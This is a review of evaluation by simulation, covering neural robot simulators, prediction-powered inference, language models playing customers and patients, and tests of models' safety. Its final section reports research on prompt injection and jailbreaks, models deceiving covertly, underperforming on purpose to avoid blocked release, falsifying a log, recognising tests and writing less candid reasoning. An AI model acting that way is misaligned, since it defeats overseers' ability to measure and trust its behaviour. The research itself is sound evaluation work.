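*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that is itself a neural network, trained on recordings of a real robot to predict the next video frame after each movement. The team tested four types of policy on four tasks, each from 20 matched starting positions. They report strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores on all four tasks, with slightly inflated simulated scores on three. They included policies at intermediate stages of training, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve because half-trained and finished policies are easier to tell apart than two good ones. The starting positions also came from the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the result may not hold outside it.

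### Few policies and chosen tasks

Three policies are too few to establish a correlation. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve, three policies would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher about one time in seven. With five policies, this would happen about one time in 50. Even with five policies, the usual 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. Running more attempts with the same policies makes each score more precise but doesn't add points to the comparison.

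SimFoundry's correlation between simulated and real results was at least 0.81 on each of its seven tasks, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. However, the tasks are not fully independent tests because the same policies appear repeatedly, and some of those policies are versions of the same model.

The choice of tasks also affects the correlation. Ranawaka and colleagues gave the two groups of policies different tasks so that the results would not all be zero. This is sensible, because a task that every policy fails can't show which policy is better. The correlation is also undefined when every simulated score is zero, as happened on the rubbish task when the team tested the same policies in PolaRiS, a competing simulator. But the published correlations therefore come from tasks on which these policies were known to differ, and a buyer's task may not be one of them.

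The three-simulator comparison warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking, since it covers one robot and a limited set of tabletop tasks. A high published correlation is a good reason to try a simulator, but the buyer still needs paired trials with the robot and objects they intend to use.

### Prediction-powered inference

A depot deciding whether to buy a robot needs an estimate of its real success rate, which a correlation cannot provide. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses a few real results to correct the bias of many simulated or predicted ones. Researchers have applied it to galaxy classification, with people labelling a few images and a computer model labelling the rest.

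The method relies on a simple identity. In any trial, the real result equals the simulated result plus the difference between them, so the same is true of the averages:

average real result = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated)

Simulation can estimate the first term on the right from thousands of runs. Paired trials estimate the second. If f is a simulated result, Y is a real result, N is the number of simulations and n is the number of pairs, then

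estimate = (1/N) Σf + (1/n) Σ(Y − f)

where the first sum covers the large set of simulations and the second covers the pairs.

Suppose the tester with the 60 parcels simulates another 1,000, and the robot succeeds with 80% of them. With the original 60, it succeeded 60% of the time in reality and 75% in simulation. The estimated real success rate is 0.80 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.65.

The estimate is higher than the 60% measured in reality because the 60 parcels seem to have been slightly harder than average. In simulation, the robot managed 75% of them, compared with 80% of the larger group. The estimate is much lower than 80% because the paired results showed that the simulator overestimates how often the robot succeeds.

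The correction works however biased the simulator is, but the large set of simulations must have the same mix of conditions as the paired trials. If the simulated parcels are mostly boxes and the real ones include many soft bags, the estimate will be wrong, and its confidence interval will not reflect the error.

### Why more simulation stops helping

When the large set of simulations is separate from the pairs, the variance of the estimate (its standard error squared) is

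variance = σ_f² / N + σ_d² / n

Here σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_d² is the variance of the real-minus-simulated difference. For the parcels, the variance of the estimate is 0.16/1,000 + 0.161/60, or about 0.0028, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 65% plus or minus 10.4 points. The 60 real results alone would give 60% plus or minus 12.4 points. To match the narrower interval without simulation, the tester would need about 84 real trials.

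More simulations shrink only the first term, which is already small. A million simulated parcels would reduce the margin from 10.4 points to 10.1, and adding more would not reduce it further. The remaining uncertainty is about how wrong the simulator is, and only more paired trials can reduce that.

Simulation helps only if the difference varies less than the real results do. With σ_Y² as the variance of the real results and ρ as the correlation between real and simulated results,

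σ_d² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

The variance σ_d² is smaller than σ_Y² only when ρ is greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y). If real and simulated results are equally variable, the correlation has to be above 0.5. For the 60 parcels it is 0.63. If the simulator had the same overall success rate but its failures were unrelated to the real ones, σ_d² would be 0.43, compared with 0.24 for σ_Y². The estimate would still be right on average, but its margin of error would be about 17 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

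The correlation in this condition measures how well a simulator predicts which objects or situations will cause trouble for one particular policy, which is what prediction-powered inference needs. The robot studies reported a different correlation, one that compared average scores across policies. A simulator can rank five policies perfectly without predicting which objects or situations will cause trouble for any one of them.

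### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real Franka Panda robot arm and called their version SureSim. One of the policies they tested had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, from 200 demonstrations, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other things.

The team gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from one photograph. They copied the camera positions, a scan of the room and the texture of the table into the simulator. For the additional simulations, they used up to 700 objects from an existing library.

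Individual attempts were hard to predict because the policy's choices are partly random and small changes in lighting or position can alter the outcome. The team therefore paired each object's average real score with its average simulated score. The real average covered five attempts from different positions, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and the simulated average covered 100 attempts from positions close to those five.

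The team repeated each analysis with 100 random selections of 60 objects from the set of 120. They also used more than 2,100 additional simulations to test π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on seven objects. They computed 90% confidence intervals with a method that remains valid for small samples.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Saving in real trials |
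|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, simulation reduced the average width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Testing 60 objects with simulation gave roughly the same precision as testing 80 without it, or 25% fewer objects. The large-sample formula would predict a bigger reduction, since the variance fell by almost half. Badithela and colleagues used a more conservative method, which is a reasonable trade-off for an interval that holds with only 60 pairs.

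In the last row, the condition on variance fails. π0 had an average real score of 0.983 from the three easier positions, so its real scores varied very little, and the simulator did not predict that variation. The real-minus-simulated difference varied twice as much as the real scores did, and additional simulations did not help.

One weakness is that the additional objects came from a different collection than the real ones, although the team removed types of object that had no real counterpart. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The correction from the pairs added only 0.005, so the estimate was about 0.78, while the average real score was 0.825. Part of that gap may be chance, but if the additional objects were harder, the method was estimating performance on a different mix of objects.

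Nobody knows the robot's true average over every object it might meet, so the team could not directly check whether the real-world intervals contained it. In a separate check, they treated one simulator setting as reality and took the true value from 400 held-out cases. A competing method, which lacks SureSim's guarantee for small samples, appeared to miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew.

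The saving also has to justify the work of setting up the simulation. Testing 20 fewer objects at five attempts each saves 100 attempts on the robot, but the team had to build 120 object models, scan a room and calibrate two cameras. That may not be worthwhile for a single test. It makes more sense for a developer who will test new versions of a policy on the same objects every month.

### How many real trials to run

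A sensible way to begin is with a pilot of perhaps 20 or 30 paired trials. If the real-minus-simulated difference varies more than the real results, the tester should spend the remaining budget on real trials alone. If it varies clearly less, the pilot gives a rough value for σ_d². With enough simulations to make their own contribution negligible, the number of pairs needed for a 95% margin of h is about

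n = 1.96² × σ_d² / h²

For the parcel robot, with 100,000 simulations, the numbers are:

| Margin either way | Real trials without simulation | Paired trials with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 93 | 62 |
| 5 points | 369 | 248 |
| 2 points | 2,305 | 1,569 |

Simulation reduces the number of real trials needed by about a third at every level of precision. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many real trials, with or without a simulator. Many robotics studies report success rates based on 20 to 40 real trials, and with 30 trials the margin of error can be as large as 18 percentage points.

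Only independent trials count as separate data points. Badithela and colleagues counted objects rather than attempts, so five attempts with the same toy made one data point for the tomato policy. If the depot wants a separate estimate for one category, such as soft bags, it needs enough pairs of simulated and real results from that category alone.

Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the measured success rate too high, so the tester should fix the number of trials before starting, unless the statistical method allows for early stopping. Pilot trials that led to changes in the policy or the simulator do not count towards the total.

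These formulas become unreliable when failures are very rare, as does the approximate confidence interval for a demonstration with no failures. If the robot succeeds with all 60 parcels in both settings, the estimate of σ_d² is zero, but by the rule of three the real and simulated results could still disagree on up to about 5% of parcels.

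## Replacing simulated users with real people

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, and it often has to work with a customer, patient or colleague. Developers rarely have enough people for thousands of test conversations, so a second language model plays the person. This simulated user can behave differently from a real person. To measure its errors, researchers replace it with real people and keep the agent and the tasks the same.

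### How a language model plays a customer

Much of this research uses the customer-service tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. The model playing the customer gets a private instruction. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also says that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".

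When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer the required figures. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. This check is quick and objective, but it works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that left a choice open, whereas real customers often don't know exactly what they want. The researchers also note that a score of 1 does not guarantee success, because an agent might process a return without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

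Because a program can repeat the same task many times, τ-bench also measures consistency. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen just 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

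*MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents through conversations with users, describes a later version, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support. An unrealistic customer is a bigger problem in training, because the agent may learn habits that suit only that customer.

### The same agent with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

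The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient. The human figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the 14-point gap, although luck probably raised the 77.8% somewhat because it is the highest of 31 results.

Four of the simulators were models that their developers had specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent did worse with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role instructions, so a simulator that makes the agent's job harder is not necessarily more realistic.

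Some of the clearest differences in behaviour involved GPT-4o and UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
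| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, and later admitted to being unsure which order it was. The person sent eight messages in total. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered the same questions in full sentences and finished in three messages. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent for help.

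Zhou and colleagues call simulated users an "easy mode" for the agent, which seldom has to deal with an impatient customer or a half-explained request. The simulated users' polished messages might also help a capable agent recognise that it is being tested.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style (D1), how the customer gives out information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Each is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

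100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives GPT-4o a score of 48. It scores only 7 for very short messages.

The fifth measure is about outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and found the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks and ignoring its direction, is the expected calibration error (ECE). The sixth, Eval, shows how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match those people gave in a questionnaire. The index is the plain average:

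User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

| Customer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
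| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best score of the 31 simulators. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at simulating customers, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer and stronger model than Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 13 points lower.

The single score can mislead a developer who mainly wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved very unlike a person and came near the bottom of the index, but its outcome error was 8.1 points, the same as the error from using one group of people to predict another's results. The behavioural scores matter more to a developer who is training an agent on the conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately for this reason.

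### The database and the customer disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers were only weakly related to the automatic score. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

This is partly because the automatic score can't distinguish a completed request from one that the agent correctly refused under company policy. Some tasks in this version of τ-bench also have known faults. The participants' judgement is also imperfect. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid, or may believe an agent that has changed the wrong order. A company needs to know both whether the agent did the right thing and whether the customer was satisfied.

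Using a language model's ratings of an agent in place of users' ratings does not work well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

### An attempt to fix a simulator by prompting

Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a simulator to behave more like a person. They gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They then compared it with the standard prompt on 50 tasks:

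| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Outcome error (ECE) | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

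The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give out information, as intended. But it also made the simulator twice as uncertain as people, and the simulator expressed less emotion despite being prompted to show frustration. The agent's success rates with the simulator became a worse guide to its results with people. One prompt for one model doesn't prove that prompting can't work, but the result shows that a developer who corrects some behaviours needs to check the rest again.

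The study's human data has limits too. The participants were role-playing, and someone trying to recover their own money may be more persistent or less patient. They were mostly English-speaking, all lived in one country and all talked to one agent. Zhou and colleagues retested five simulators with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked in much the same order, but that test had no human participants. The behavioural measures mostly count words and patterns, so an angry word counts as a reaction to an error even if the agent made none.

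The researchers also used GPT-5 to score how well each participant had played the part and answered the questionnaire, and they kept only the human conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the most unusual behaviour, the study would make people look more uniform than they are.

### Four countries and two American dialects

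In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

Before involving people, the researchers tried four models as the customer on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore report an improvement of nearly nine points by changing only the model that plays the customer.

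The 18 tasks came from six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. On the three hardest tasks, the agent had failed every simulated run but succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. On three moderately difficult tasks, it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of conversations with people.

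The researchers' choice of tasks probably explains some of the first error. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and a score of zero can only go up. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, though it comes from only three tasks.

Among the American participants, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

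| Group | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect were correlated in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulated results were off by an average of 18.9 points for both Indian participants and AAVE speakers. The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries.

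The real success rates of the two dialect groups differ by 11.2 points, so any single simulated rate must be wrong by at least 5.6 points for at least one group.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people. A developer who studied only simulated failures might concentrate on how the agent uses its tools and neglect how it handles misunderstandings.

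In both studies, simulated customers were about two or three times as polite as people, and prompting was an unreliable remedy. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its results fitted AAVE speakers better and speakers of Standard American English worse. Giving it a local name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6.

The two studies differ on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators overestimated the agent's performance, while Seshadri and colleagues found that whether this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. On average, their simulated result was also too high, at 50.0% compared with 45.2% for the American participants. The studies used different agents and mostly different tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues removed personality details from the instructions.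 A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a standard amount taken from either study.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, then decided what care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

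The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
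|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients helped by the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People helped by the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

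Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, many participants failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model offered. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

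The simulated patients reproduced just over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care. They also varied far less than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

The simulation also poorly predicted which situations people would find difficult. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating human scores to simulated scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a situation ten points harder for simulated patients was also ten points harder for people. For choosing care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, or essentially no relationship. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten situations per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation.

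The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or might panic.

### AMIE with real clinic patients

Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has been tested with simulated patients, actors and real patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) describe how the original version learned partly from conversations with itself. One copy played the doctor and another the patient, and a critic model suggested improvements. The developers then added the improved conversations to the training data, along with real medical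 dialogues.

"Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence" compared AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, with 20 primary care doctors in 159 text consultations with trained actors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. In a separate test with simulated patients, it coped with many personalities but was less accurate when the patient had a poor command of English.

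*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested a later version with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. This version used Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without special medical training. The developers used simulated patients only to refine its instructions, so the study does not directly test a system trained on simulated dialogues.

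Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor, who received the transcript. A second doctor watched every chat live and could stop it on safety grounds. None of the 100 chats needed stopping, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Three times, the supervising doctor spoke to the patient about something AMIE had missed or got wrong, or to rule out an emergency.

For 90% of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one. Its first suggestion was right for 56%. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. These results were more even than those with actors, where AMIE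 had outperformed doctors on nearly every measure.

These results are encouraging, but the 90% may be too high. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often the doctor's own conclusion. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's list first and, as with Watson, some may have deferred to it. That also makes the comparison between AMIE and the doctors less independent than it looks.

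The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, as well as people whose main language was not English or who had only a mobile phone. It therefore could not test whether the weakness with poor English seen in simulation also occurred with real people. Halfway through, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results combine two versions.

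AMIE's success is compatible with the findings of Bean and colleagues. AMIE questions patients methodically, which should make them less likely to leave out symptoms, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to tell a general chatbot. The Boston study also scored AMIE's list of diagnoses, and a doctor made the final decision. Bean and colleagues' British study scored what participants concluded after the conversation.

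### Combining simulated and human tests

A developer can compare agents on all the tasks with simulated users, preferably played by several different models, and then give a smaller selection of tasks to people. Zhou and colleagues do not recommend repeating every simulated test with people. The developer should stratify the smaller selection by dividing the tasks into kinds and sampling from each, including easy and hard tasks. Difficulty labels should come from separate runs, to avoid the selection effect in the 18-task study. The people should include enough members of each group that will use the agent to give a separate result for that group.

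Suppose a shop is choosing between agents A and B. It tests each agent on each kind of request with 200 people, or 800 in all, and gets these invented results:

| Request | Share of real requests | A, simulated | B, simulated | A, people | B, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| Complicated | 40% | 70% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 83.2% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 72.6% |

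If W is a request's share of real use, p the success rate and n the number of people, the weighted total and its variance are

total = Σ W·p

variance = Σ W²·p(1 − p) / n

With real users, B leads by 2.2 points, plus or minus 5.8. The shop can't conclude that B is better, but A is very unlikely to lead by more than 3.6 points, so the test did not reproduce A's 8.4-point lead in simulation. The shop could choose on price, or test more people with complicated requests, where the simulated results were furthest from the human ones. If it also has simulated results for the same tasks, it can use prediction-powered inference to correct its estimate of each agent's success rate.

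Human conversations that the shop uses to improve its simulator no longer count as held-out data. Paid participants are still playing a part, so the last stage should involve customers with real requests, starting with a small number under supervision. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then stopped recruiting until they had read every transcript.

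## Predicting a language model's behaviour in use from artificial tests

Tests with simulated customers measure whether an agent can do a job. Developers also need to predict how often a language model will do something it shouldn't, such as lie about its work or help someone commit a crime. Many tests for this are also artificial. A researcher or another model writes the request, invents the company the tested model supposedly works for, and adds a reason to misbehave.

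### When training and tests come from similar sources

Developers increasingly generate training material the same way they generate tests, so a model can do well on a safety test because it was trained on similar artificial examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, describes training it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red generates prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to test the model, which resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% previously. This result is good evidence that the model resists attacks like GPT-Red's, but much weaker evidence that it would resist attacks nobody has thought of yet.

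OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Sensibly, it took half the prompts from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data. A high score on that half shows that Astra did not merely learn one attacker's habits, although a model still wrote the prompts.

An improvement on artificial tests can also look much smaller on realistic material. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the reasoning model o3 to apply written rules against deception. They then measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. Across more than 180 artificial environments, which other researchers had built independently of the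 training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

The two results come from different methods, so they are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One explanation it offers is that the model could tell when it was being tested.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

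Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Researchers cannot observe this recognition directly, so they measure it indirectly. They can show a finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test or real use. They can also search the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for statements that this is a test. They can broaden the search to metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer.

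Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Artificial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy classified the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning stated that this was an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

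The artificial tests in the second row all measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The fresh copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of cases. In the other cases, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing that down. Neither measure shows which happened.

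Training can make a model more aware of being tested without anyone intending it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) re-examined a training run from the work with Apollo, part of o3's training to solve problems by trial and error, before any safety training. During this run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. Spotting these terms took extensive manual reading, because a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

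Newer models show more awareness of being tested on at least some measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model made explicit statements about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes the rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". The measures can disagree. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explicit statements were more common in Opus 4.8 than in other recent Claude models, but results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong.

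Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs of one contrived test. The post argues that the true rate of awareness may be higher, because a more capable model may write down less of its reasoning. This is speculation, but it gets some support from OpenAI's own findings that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If future tests show fewer explicit mentions of grading, the cause could therefore be less awareness or less candid reasoning.

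### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, OpenAI and Apollo edited models' chains of thought. The models schemed more often when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted it. This is evidence that awareness of being tested caused some of the good behaviour.

Anthropic has tried a different intervention, suppressing patterns in a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that this made Opus 4.6 modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos Preview, describes a similar result, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking.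 Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

These interventions may change more than the researchers intend. A model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a strange request is a test. If so, suppressing that thought would also weaken a defence that works in real use.

Awareness does not always accompany better behaviour. One of the o3 tests checked whether the model deliberately underperformed after it found out that a high score would prevent its release. Between the end of the problem-solving run and the released model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of cases and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become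 more honest in that test or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

Testers cannot correct a score by assuming that every model behaves better by a fixed amount when it notices a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo, after testing early versions of Opus 4.6, gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

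### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Tests built from real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than artificial tests do. OpenAI called them "production evaluations" in December 2025. In a follow-up paper, Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation and compare its predictions with what happened after release.

The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes information that identifies the users. It cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. An automated audit looks for new kinds of fault. Another model then grades the replies for each known fault, and the share of replies with that fault is its predicted rate. After release, the same grading model measures the actual rate in real conversations with the new model.

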